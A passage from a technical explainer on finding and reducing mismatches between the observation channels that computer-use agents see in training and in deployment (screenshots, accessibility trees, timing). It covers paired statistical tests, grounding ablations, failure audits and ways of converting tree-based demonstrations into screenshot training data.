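The gap depends partly on the model's speed. In Li and Shi's tests, each Grok-4 call took 80 to 180 seconds. With a capture every 100 seconds, the chance of seeing the same notification is 2%. Switching to a slower model therefore changes the observation channel even if the harness stays the same.

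Screenshot timing can also differ between training and deployment. Agents trained in Lu and colleagues' environment see only fully loaded pages, but a harness that takes screenshots sooner would show them partly loaded ones.

Li and Shi built a layer of software, the *Agent-Computer Observation Interface*, that keeps watching while the model is thinking:

1. It samples the screen about three times a second and discards a sample if less than 1% of the pixels have changed. The model receives up to five of the remaining images with its next screenshot.
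2. It transcribes any speech.
3. It has the model write a short note about what is new on the screen. The notes stay in the agent's record after the harness has dropped the old images.

In one task, five customer reviews rotate on a page, one at a time, so no single screenshot can show them all. The agent has to count the reviews that contain the word "excellent". Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept notes as the reviews went by and answered correctly on its third step.

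The benchmark has 100 browser tasks that involve things like podcasts, video calls, live dashboards and brief notifications. This table shows how many tasks each model completed:

| Model | Usual screenshots | Plus page elements and a structured record | Plus images, speech and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
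| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |

The whole system more than doubled Claude's score, but only part of the gain comes from watching between screenshots. The setup in the middle column adds a more structured record of earlier steps and a list of elements from the page's DOM, but no images or sound. These additions account for 19 of Claude's 44 extra tasks. On 50 silent pages that never change, Claude went from completing 43 tasks to completing all 50, even though the system captured only seven extra images in the entire test.

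The element list mattered even more for OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-2 on 12 tasks with sound. The model recognized the names and figures accurately but couldn't pick out the right form field from a screenshot, and completed two of the tasks. With the list, it completed 11.

Much of the remaining gain comes from sound, which screenshots cannot capture at any setting. To measure the effect of the images alone, Li and Shi added them to a system that already had speech and notes. Claude completed 10 more tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 6 more, but GPT-5.4 completed 2 fewer and the newer Gemini 3 Flash completed 12 fewer. The software's method of choosing images made no measurable difference.

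For Gemini 3 Flash, the number of images may have mattered more than their content. On 50 visual tasks, it completed 24 without extra images, 18 with them, and 17 with random noise in their place. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but they fit the possibility that extra images are an unfamiliar format for a model used to one screenshot per step.

Extra observation also takes time to process, which slowed Claude's reactions and lowered its score from five to two in the benchmark's ten games.

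These results probably overstate the benefit for everyday work. Li and Shi chose tasks that need sound or attention to change, and they ran most configurations only once. Claude with the full system scored 82, then 78 and 76 in two more runs. On 12 tasks with different recordings, Claude completed 11 with the full system and the same number with screenshots alone. This tie doesn't show that listening is useless, because the screenshot-only version got all nine spoken tasks right without hearing anything. It must have guessed the answers, known them already or found them on the page.

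## How can a mismatch be found before deployment?

A developer can look for a mismatch in six steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first two need only the harness and some screens from the software the agent will operate. The next three run the agent under different observations and compare the results, and the last sorts the agent's failures by cause.

### Step 1: write down the channel

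The developer starts with a table of what the agent receives in training, in testing and in deployment. For an invented payroll agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Training | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot of a remote desktop |
| Filters | Drops hidden and off-screen elements | Drops hidden elements | Cuts off whatever is outside the window |
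| Element order | Order in the page's code | Top to bottom | No list |
| Resolution | No image | 1280 × 720 | 1920 × 1080, shrunk to 1280 × 720 |
| Action format | `click [17]` | `click [17]` | `click (412, 633)` |
| Timing | After the page has loaded | After the page has loaded | One second after each action |

Here the test differs from deployment in every row, so a good test score would be weak evidence that the agent will work.

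The name of a format doesn't fully describe it. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on web controls such as date pickers and sliders, using several observation channels. Their "AX-tree" mode sends a screenshot along with the accessibility tree, while other benchmarks use similar names for a tree alone. Another mode has the same 20-step limit as the rest but allows up to four actions per step, so an agent can take up to 80 actions instead of 20. Guan and colleagues disclose this, but a developer who noted only "20 steps" would miss it. They also strip test-only labels from every page, removing the kind of identifier that Bedi and colleagues' hospital agents could use.

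In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) recommend holding constant and publishing the operating-system image, the application versions and the packages that carry out the agent's actions. Saved model requests are a safer source for the table than configuration files, because software between the screen and the model may resize an image or reorder a list.

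The table shows where the channels differ, but not which differences matter. For a closed model, the developer may also have to leave most of the training column blank.

### Step 2: measure what the channel leaves out

The next step is to compare the deployment channel with the software itself. People carry out a few dozen real tasks while the harness records the observations the agent would have received. A reviewer then lists the controls and facts each person needed, and checks whether the recorded observations include them with the right name, state and position.

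Recording whole tasks is better than sampling opening screens, because many menus and pop-ups exist only after a click. Guan and colleagues replay human recordings for this reason. The reviewer should also check whether the observation shows which elements are currently usable. Takeshita and colleagues found that a tree can list everything on a page without showing that a dialog is blocking most of it.

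Xu and Wang found a parser that misread fewer elements overall but more of the ones their agent needed, so an overall element error rate is not enough to find a mismatch. Published coverage figures differ so much between collections of apps that they can't replace a sample from the target software.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If the reviewer checks 60 needed controls and finds every one, the true share of missing controls could still be almost 5%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. At that rate, if missing controls are scattered at random, 46% of tasks that need 12 controls would lack at least one. The reviewer would have to check about 300 controls and find them all to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

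This step can show that a task is impossible in the deployment channel, but not whether the agent can use the information the channel provides.

### Step 3: run the same tasks in both channels

The developer gives the agent each task twice, once in its training channel and once in its deployment channel. The model version, starting state and time limit should stay the same. The instructions and actions should change only as far as the channel requires.

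Suppose the results for 200 tasks are:

| | Solved in the deployment channel | Failed in the deployment channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in the training channel** | 110 | 30 |
| **Failed in the training channel** | 10 | 50 |

Success falls from 140 tasks to 120, or from 70% to 60%. The 160 tasks with the same result in both channels don't affect that difference, so the question is whether 30 losses against 10 gains could be chance. If the channel made no difference, each of those 40 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the split would be close to 20 and 20. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains,

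$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

An imbalance at least this large would occur with probability $p \approx 0.002$ if the channel made no difference. The 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 16 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the results as two unrelated groups of 200 would widen the interval to about 1 to 19 points.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the channels are equivalent. With 12 losses and 8 gains, the drop is 2 points, but the interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6. A developer who can tolerate a loss of up to 5 points still doesn't know whether the agent is good enough. It helps to choose that tolerance before seeing the results.

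Guan and colleagues' results show why each developer has to run this test on their own model. They gave six models the same 2,910 tasks in three channels, using one harness. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Tree and screenshot | Set-of-marks | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
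| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34.2 points lower without the tree, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. Someone who tested only with the tree would have ranked GPT-5 mini above GPT-5.4, even though it was far behind on screenshots. The gap between tree and screenshot was also wider on cluttered and tightly spaced pages, so test tasks should use pages as crowded as those in the real software. The tasks in this comparison were short, with a median of two steps for a person, and needed little planning, so the gaps could be smaller or larger on long tasks.

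A paired test can also miss a real mismatch if each task always starts from the same screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's successful runs and wrote a script that replayed the clicks and keystrokes without any screen input. The script completed 71.1% of OSWorld's tasks, and the model completed 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, visual theme and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. An agent that has memorised a sequence of actions hardly needs its observations, so it could do equally well in both channels during testing and then fail in one on real work. The payroll tests should therefore vary the names, amounts and row order.

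McNemar's test assumes that tasks are independent, which isn't quite true of tasks in the same program. If one unreadable menu in one program caused 25 of the 30 losses, the small $p$-value would be misleading about other programs. D'Oro and colleagues recommend calculating the success rate for each program and then averaging the rates. To get an interval, they repeatedly resample the task types within each program, along with their variations and attempts.

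Even a clear drop may only mean that the deployment channel is harder to use. To check, the developer can run the same comparison on the model from before it was trained on these tasks, as Mo and colleagues did in EntWorld, and see whether the gap grew with training. The developer can also ask a person to do some of the failed tasks using only the agent's observations. If the person succeeds, the observations contained enough information to do those tasks.

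### How many runs does the comparison need?

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, even when the observation channel stays the same. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. Newer models can be much steadier. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 OSWorld tasks and in none of the runs on six, so its result varied on only two tasks.

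Setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that total scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Small numerical differences in the model's hardware and software were enough to make runs diverge.

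A developer should therefore run the training channel twice before comparing it with anything else. Suppose the second run changes the result on 20 of the 200 payroll tasks. The switch of channel changed 40, so about half of those changes are what ordinary repetition would produce. With $n$ tasks and $R$ runs of each task in each channel, the standard error of the measured drop is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{v}{R}\right)}$$

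Here $\sigma_d^2$ measures how much the true effect of the channel varies from task to task, and $v$ is the run-to-run noise in the two channels together. In this example, $v$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_d^2$ is 0.09. More runs reduce only the noise, while more tasks reduce both terms:

| Tasks | Runs per channel | Total attempts | 95% interval for a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 4.0 to 16.0 |
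| 200 | 3 | 1,200 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 5.7 to 14.3 |

Running 400 tasks once each gives a narrower interval than running 200 tasks five times each, with fewer than half the attempts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 99 programming problems, where unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals by at most 23%. Running each problem two or three times was still worthwhile because it showed how much of the variation was noise.

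The calculation changes if the developer cares only about these particular tasks, such as the same five forms every day. Repetition is then the only source of precision. If a channel's total score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points between runs, detecting a difference of $\delta$ points with 80% probability takes roughly

$$R \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs in each channel. Published values of $\sigma$ differ widely. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark on live websites, found at most 1.4 points. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint, found about 4 to 5 points for an older OpenAI computer-use model. The table shows what these would imply:

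| Benchmark | $\sigma$ | Runs to detect 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PersonaTrail* | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues (coding) | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| *cua-speedrun* | 1.8 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| *PPT-Eval* | 5 | 4 | 16 | 98 |

These figures are rough guides for planning, because the formula assumes $\sigma$ is known and some estimates come from only three runs. They still show that a developer can often detect a large mismatch with one or two runs, while a difference of 2 points may not be worth pursuing.

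Average success can understate a loss of reliability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also applied McNemar's test to repeated runs, counting a task as solved only if every run succeeded. When two of Claude's three runs had cosmetic changes to the screen, its average success fell 2.7 points, from 70.2% to 67.5%, and the share of tasks it solved every time fell 5.5 points, from 61.2% to 55.7%. The second measure is probably more relevant for payroll.

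Some runs fail because of the equipment rather than the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that ended because credit ran out or the test machine died. A developer comparing channels should count such runs for each channel before dropping them. If the harness often crashes while reading a large tree, it will presumably do the same in deployment.

### Step 4: supply perfect grounding

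If success falls, the next step is to measure how much of the loss comes from failing to locate the controls. The agent describes its next action in words, a person or a program with access to the software's structure selects the control that the description identifies, and the harness clicks it. The agent still makes every decision, but misplaced clicks no longer cause failures.

Suppose success is 70% in the training channel, 60% in the deployment channel, and 68% in the deployment channel with perfect grounding. The share of the loss that returns is

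$$\frac{68 - 60}{70 - 60} = 80\%$$

Some of that gain may not come from the mismatch, so the test needs a control in the training channel. Perfect grounding might also raise success there, say from 70% to 75%. The gap between the channels would then shrink from 10 points to 7, so bad clicks would explain only 3 points of it.

The person who selects the controls can also skew the test by filling in details the plan leaves out. On the payroll page, the description "click Approve" fits three buttons. Someone who knows that the task concerns Lindgren will be tempted to pick the right one, and the test will then count a vague plan as a good one. It is better to hide the task from this person and to decide in advance that ambiguous descriptions count as failures.

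This test dates from early 2024, when Zheng and colleagues had people match the descriptions of their web agent, SeeAct, to elements on the page. The percentages of correct steps on saved pages from Mind2Web were:

| What was new to the agent | A person matched the description | The model chose from a text list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 61.9 | 39.1 | 22.8 |
| The website | 65.0 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
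| The subject area | 62.1 | 42.0 | 20.1 |

On live websites, human help made more difference on longer tasks. With that help, the agent completed about half of all tasks on live websites but only 13.3% on saved pages. Zheng and colleagues explain that the saved data marks only one route through each site as correct, although several may work. A perfect-grounding test therefore needs software that responds to the agent, or it will count alternative routes as planning errors.

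Researchers have since extended the idea to other abilities. Xu and Wang's phone experiment tested the agent with perfect perception by replacing the parser's output with correct elements. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that move around and handle objects in a simulator, has three such aids. One correctly describes what is in view, another reports whether the last action worked, and the third estimates how many failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had stopped at the right moment. The description leaves out objects outside the current view so that it doesn't give the agent information the channel lacks.

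*SCOPER* treats the gains as the effects of particular kinds of help, not as measures of how important each ability is, and the same caution applies here. Either better grounding or better checking could fix a missed click that the agent fails to notice, so the gains from the two aids can overlap and needn't add up to the total loss.

### Step 5: hide or alter one channel at a time

Many agents receive both a screenshot and a tree, and their scores don't show which one they rely on. A developer can find out by running the same tasks without one of them. The success rate of Mo and colleagues' trained agent fell far more without the tree than without the screenshot, which would be important to know before moving the agent to a remote desktop.

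An agent may do worse without an input because it needed the missing information, or only because it has never seen an empty field and handles it badly. To tell which, the developer can keep the input's format but replace its contents, for example with a screenshot of an unrelated page or a tree with scrambled names.

The clearest test is to make the two inputs disagree. In a copy of the payroll system with no real money in it, the developer swaps the names of the "Approve" and "Reject" buttons in the tree and leaves the screen unchanged. An agent trying to approve is following the tree if it clicks the button that looks like "Reject", and the screenshot if it clicks the one that looks like "Approve". The MERJ experiment with misleading labels on the "Save" and "Cancel" buttons worked similarly. An agent that notices the conflict and asks the user is safer than one that follows either input,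 although a test that counts only completed tasks would mark it as a failure.

If removing either input alone doesn't hurt performance, the agent may be able to switch to the other one, or it may need neither. *WeaveBench* (2026) reports an example of the second case. GPT-5.5 attempted OSWorld's desktop tasks with only a command line, so it could change files and settings but couldn't see the screen. It did about as well as it did with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The tasks, environment and grading were the same in both conditions, but the grader was an AI judge instead of the benchmark's own checks.

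That result matters for any harness that lets the agent run commands or write programs. Before trusting a comparison between screenshots and trees, the developer should hide both and see which tasks the agent can still do, because the developer can't learn much about either channel from those tasks.

### Step 6: sort the failures by stage

The last step is to trace each failure to where it began, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent pressed the wrong button or pressed the right one too early.

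Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, built a benchmark for this purpose. Its 305 Linux tasks have 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal therefore looks different from one that fails at the first. The benchmark also measures how often each kind of action makes progress. A few of the results, in percent, are:

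| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| Minimax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 |

Minimax M3's keyboard actions usually helped, but most of its clicks didn't. Recordings show it trying to close a window and missing the X button. GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite pattern, so improving its clicking would probably help less.

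All of these runs used screenshots, so they don't measure a mismatch. A developer could apply the same method to the paired runs from step 3. If clicks became much less useful in the deployment channel while typing stayed about as useful, poor grounding would be the leading explanation, but not the only possible one, because an accurate click on a wrongly chosen button also makes no progress.

The action percentages depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It agreed with human reviewers on whether a subgoal was complete in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement between people. It was worse at deciding whether a single step made progress, scoring 74.7 on a 100-point measure of agreement, compared with 94.1 for people. The table relies on these step-level judgements, so the large contrast for Minimax M3 is more trustworthy than the small differences between the leading models.

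### How often is grounding really to blame?

Dong and colleagues' July 2026 audit gives strong reason not to blame grounding by default when a benchmark marks a run as failed. AI judges examined 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the judges disagreed. The audit concluded that 23 of the failure verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the benchmark's check had rejected it. The other seven involved broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

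Five more cases were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures:

| Where the failure began | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution, including grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Checking the result | 48 | 39.3% |
| Something else | 6 | 4.9% |
| Unclear | 8 | 6.6% |

Only nine failures (7.4%) were grounding errors. The most common problem, repeating an action that had no effect, accounted for 36. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

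The audit didn't compare channels, so it can't show what happens when an agent moves to an unfamiliar one. An agent that has only named elements could have a very different mix of failures when it has to give coordinates. Grounding may also have contributed to some of the 36 repeated actions. If an agent misses a button and keeps clicking the same empty spot, the audit's rules can classify the run as a failure to notice. Even if all 36 started with a missed click, grounding would account for at most 45 of the 122 failures, or 37%, and the "ALL RESULTS" case suggests that the true number is lower.

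The diagnoses are uncertain, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately about causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the audit is a good reason to compare the mix of failures in the two channels before trying to improve grounding. If planning errors are equally common in both, they aren't what the new channel changed.

Wrong verdicts also affect the paired test. In the payroll example, each of the 40 tasks that changed has one failure verdict, and at the audit's rate about six of those verdicts would be wrong. If all six were among the 30 losses, the true split would be 24 to 10, the drop would be 7 points, and $p$ would rise from about 0.002 to 0.016. Checking those 40 failures by hand is manageable and more useful for this result than checking all 200 tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026), an automated checker, can help identify doubtful cases.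 It disagreed with the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 recorded runs, though some of these disagreements may be the checker's own errors.

Reviewers need screenshots for this work even if the agent received only a tree. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from their two AI judges, one changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. Without screenshots, the judges also found roughly half as many successes that the benchmarks had wrongly rejected.

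Fully automatic diagnosis isn't good enough yet. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 270 failed runs on desktops and in simulated physical environments. The best set-up scored 45.5 out of 100 overall and about 39 for locating the step where the trouble started. It scored 75.7 for giving evidence for its explanations, so a wrong diagnosis can look well supported. Dong and colleagues suggest using a simpler program to flag repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, but they haven't tested its accuracy, and a slow-loading page could trigger it by mistake.

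### Could a statistical test on the inputs replace all this?

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. One version uses a classifier, like the one in the Ben-David bound, to predict which set each example came from.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such methods for detecting changes in a machine-learning system's inputs. The methods don't require anyone to label the right answers or run the agent. But such a classifier can easily tell a tree from a screenshot, so the test would only confirm what the developer wrote down in step 1. It would give the same result for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini, although one did slightly better without the tree and the other lost 34 points.

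Statisticians have tried to detect only the shifts that do harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests whether the error rate has risen instead of whether the inputs have changed, but it needs the correct answers, possibly after a delay. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead uses a second model's estimates of the errors. In its experiments on tabular data, these explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the real errors. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains several models that all do well on the old data and checks whether they disagree on the new data. Disagreement is a sensible warning sign, but models trained only on interface trees might all miss the same button in a screenshot and therefore agree.

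A large shift can improve accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted incomes from census records was 9.5 points more accurate on women than on the men it had learned from. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise would explain, which means a drop of about 4.8 points for 1,280 examples. The same formula gives 12.2 points for 200 examples, so this test would miss the 10-point drop in the payroll example. The paired test detects that drop easily because it compares results on the same tasks.

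Two-sample tests are more useful when the channel is supposed to be the same. A developer could compare screenshots from the test lab with screenshots from customers' computers, and might discover a different font, a changed scale or a new version of the parser. But the classifier may be separating the two sets only by the date on the clock in the corner. Rabanser and colleagues found that these classifiers also help describe a shift by identifying the examples most typical of it. The developer can look at those screens first and run the paired test on tasks that use them.

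## How can a mismatch be reduced?

A developer who finds a mismatch can train the agent further, change what the harness sends it, or do both. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate the effects of these choices with a short formula:

$$J = C - M$$

Here $J$ is the agent's average return in a particular harness, where return is task success minus a small penalty for drifting from the initial model. The ceiling, $C$, is the best return any policy could get in that harness. The loss, $M$, is the return this policy loses by making worse decisions than the best policy would. Training in a fixed harness changes only $M$, while a new harness can change both $C$ and $M$.

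Mu and colleagues could calculate both terms exactly because they used very simple web exercises, in which the model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose from a menu of every possible action. After training in one harness, the model completed 85.0% of the tasks. They then reversed the order of the fields in its observations, such as the instruction and the page state, without changing their contents. The ceiling stayed at 0.438, but the loss rose from 0.015 to 0.484 and success fell to 19.2%. A developer can fix a change like this without any training by having the harness restore the original order.

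Another new harness let the model make two clicks in one decision. This raised the ceiling slightly, but the loss rose about ten times as much, so success fell at first. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old one. A developer who tests a richer channel on an agent that has never used it may therefore reject a channel worth keeping. The model and tasks were tiny, so the sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to a frontier agent.

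### Turning tree demonstrations into screenshot training data

An agent that will work from screenshots can learn from screenshots, but someone has to supply the demonstrations. Agents that read trees can produce them in bulk. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, used this method to train web agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

1. A teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, does a task on a website. It reads the accessibility tree and names elements, so on the payroll page it would answer `click [17]`.
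2. The harness saves a screenshot at every step, although the teacher doesn't use it.
3. A program finds where element 17 was on the screen and rewrites the action as a point, in percentages of the image's width and height. On a 1280 × 800 screenshot, (412, 633) becomes (32.19, 79.13).
4. A language model judges whether the run completed the task, and the researchers keep only the successes.
5. A program uses the tree to make pointing exercises. It describes each clickable element by its name and role, and picks a random point inside the element, usually near the centre, as the answer. This gave more than 7 million exercises.
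6. A language model reads the tree and writes questions about the page, such as where to find financial news. The researchers delete any that mention element IDs, because "Click on Bid 32" means nothing to a student that sees only the picture. About 2.2 million questions remain.

The student gets the screenshot, the page's address and title, and a record of its last ten actions. It learns to predict the next action, along with a sentence of reasoning. Runs generated by programs and tree-reading agents make up 57% of the training mixture, human demonstrations 23%, and the pointing exercises and questions 20%.

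*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara et al., 2025) converted demonstrations in much the same way a few months earlier, replacing each element ID with the centre of the element's box. The teacher received a set-of-marks screenshot as well as the tree, and a second agent planned and checked the teacher's work. A teacher that receives the screenshot can demonstrate tasks that depend on colour or layout, which a teacher with only the tree would get wrong.

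The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed on four web benchmarks, with up to 100 steps per task:

| Agent | What it sees | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (MolmoWeb's teacher) | Tree | 85.6 | 44.8 | 55.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | Tree and set-of-marks | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 60.4 |
| o3 | Tree and set-of-marks | 79.3 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
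| GPT-4o | Tree and set-of-marks | 65.1 | 34.6 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Screenshot | 78.2 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 49.5 |
| MolmoWeb-4B | Screenshot | 75.2 | 31.3 | 35.6 | 43.8 |
| Fara-7B | Screenshot | 73.5 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 38.4 |

MolmoWeb-8B scored 7 to 14 points below its teacher but above GPT-4o, which had richer input. The results table has no row for Fara-7B's teacher, in which a second agent directs the first. The GPT-5 and o3 rows come from the same kind of agent without the second agent.

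The gap between MolmoWeb-8B and its teacher, Gemini, can't be attributed to the screenshot channel alone, because Gemini is presumably a much larger model. Gemini also only had to name its targets and read the page as text, while the student had to point at its targets and read words in an image. To isolate the channel's effect, someone would have to train the same student on the same runs with the tree as its input.

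The scores are also uncertain, because the websites are live and language models grade the runs. OpenAI's computer-use-preview scores 42.9% on Online-Mind2Web in the Fara-7B paper and 58.3% in the MolmoWeb paper. When people graded Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs, its success rate was 62% instead of 73.5%.

There is better evidence that models learn from the converted data. With an earlier version of the mixture and a 30-step limit, MolmoWeb completed 44.5% of WebVoyager's tasks after training on 1% of the data, 63.2% after 10% and 68.5% after all of it. Gupta and colleagues also collected 2,700 runs from people and 2,700 from tree-reading agents, with the same instructions. The model trained on the agents' runs completed 53.0% of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 35.4% for the model trained on people's runs.

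One proposed explanation is that people explore more and take detours. Another is that the tree gives the teacher information that isn't obvious on the screen, so it takes a more direct route. This makes the demonstrations tidy, but it also means the teacher can act on information the student will never see.

### When the teacher used something invisible

Conversion rewrites the action but adds nothing to the screenshot, so it can't close the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues described. If a teacher that reads the tree finds payment P-207 by a number that isn't visible on screen, the student gets an accurate click that nothing in the screenshot explains. Keeping only successful runs doesn't remove these examples, because the runs succeed.

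*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods in which the teacher knows more than the student, gives a driving example in which the extra knowledge was harmless. One agent learned to drive using the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent learned to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the layout could be recovered from the camera image.

A program can easily find and delete questions that mention IDs, but a text search won't find choices based on a hidden label. To look for those, a developer could drop every step whose target lies outside the screenshot, then show the remaining steps to a strong screenshot model and inspect the ones where it chooses differently. It may be better to withhold from the teacher anything the screenshot doesn't show, as Xu and Wang did with a text view that listed only visible elements. A teacher that can't see the payment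 number has to open a row to look for it, which is what the student needs to learn to do. The teacher will probably fail more often, though, so each usable demonstration will take more attempts.

A student can also learn from its own attempts. In *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), the teacher of a phone agent could see the screen that followed each action. The student did better when it learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the student's own attempts than when it copied corrected sequences. This held for all three kinds of extra information given to the teacher. Training on its own attempts gives the student practice in the situations it gets into, but it doesn't supply information missing from the screen, such as a payment number.

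Developers also have to plan demonstrations of stopping. Awadallah and colleagues had their teacher stop before anything that needs the user's permission, such as a purchase, so Fara-7B's training data includes examples of handing back control. But it includes very few examples of what to do after the user gives permission.

Conversion is fairly cheap. Awadallah and colleagues estimate that generating and checking a run costs about $1 with GPT-5. At that price, their 145,603 runs would cost about $146,000, though the $1 estimate comes from runs longer than most in the set. The developer needs a usable tree only while collecting data, so the method suits an agent that will later work through a remote desktop. But the teacher succeeds mostly on software with good trees, so the training data will include few programs with canvases or unlabelled icons, and the student may need vision most in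 those programs.

### Teaching a parser to list the whole screen

If the policy already works well with lists of screen elements, the developer can leave it unchanged and improve the screen parser that produces the lists. Xu and Wang found that using screenshots to retrain the parser raised success far more than using the same screenshots to train the policy. They had complete labels because they used a simulated phone. Complete labels are scarce for ordinary software, since most datasets label only the one element that a task needs.

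In *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026) automatically created complete labels for 771,458 web pages. Their software opens each page in a browser, takes the position and text of every element from the DOM, and drops elements that are hidden or tiny. A vision model then sorts the remaining elements into 55 types, such as buttons and menus. Another check discards pages with poor labels. The resulting dataset, *ScreenParse*, has 21 million elements.

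The researchers trained several existing models on it. In the table, "overlap" compares the total area of the boxes a model drew with the area of the true boxes, and "found" is the share of labelled elements that the model boxed reasonably tightly. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training:

| Model | Overlap, web pages | Overlap, desktop programs | Found, desktop | Found, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
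| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.8 → 58.5 | 3.0 → 9.0 | 17.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 10.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 11.1 → 50.9 | 2.5 → 20.3 | 1.8 → 8.1 | 6.8 → 10.0 |
| OmniParser V2 | 27.0 → 50.3 | 36.1 → 39.8 | 48.3 → 53.6 | 48.9 → 55.2 |

The gains are large on web pages like those in the training data and mostly small elsewhere, and Qwen3-VL-2B got worse at finding elements on phones. Gurbuz and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose labelling desktop and phone software next. They evaluated only the parser, so they haven't shown that an agent completes more tasks with it, and Xu and Wang found that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that.

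The developer needs page structure to make the labels, but afterwards needs only screenshots. A small parser adds little delay. The researchers' own model, ScreenVLM, took about 0.28 seconds per screen on one high-end graphics processor. However, a parser trained on *ScreenParse* lists 55 types of element and gives positions on a scale from 0 to 500. A policy trained on a different format could do worse with this output even if every element were correct, so the harness should translate it into the format used in the policy's training.

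### Training on several channels, or with one missing

A developer who doesn't know which channel the agent will get could train it on all of them. Some examples would have only the tree, some only the screenshot and some both, with the recorded action converted to suit the input. This is a natural response to the results of Mo and colleagues, whose trained agents improved greatly with both inputs but very little with either one alone.

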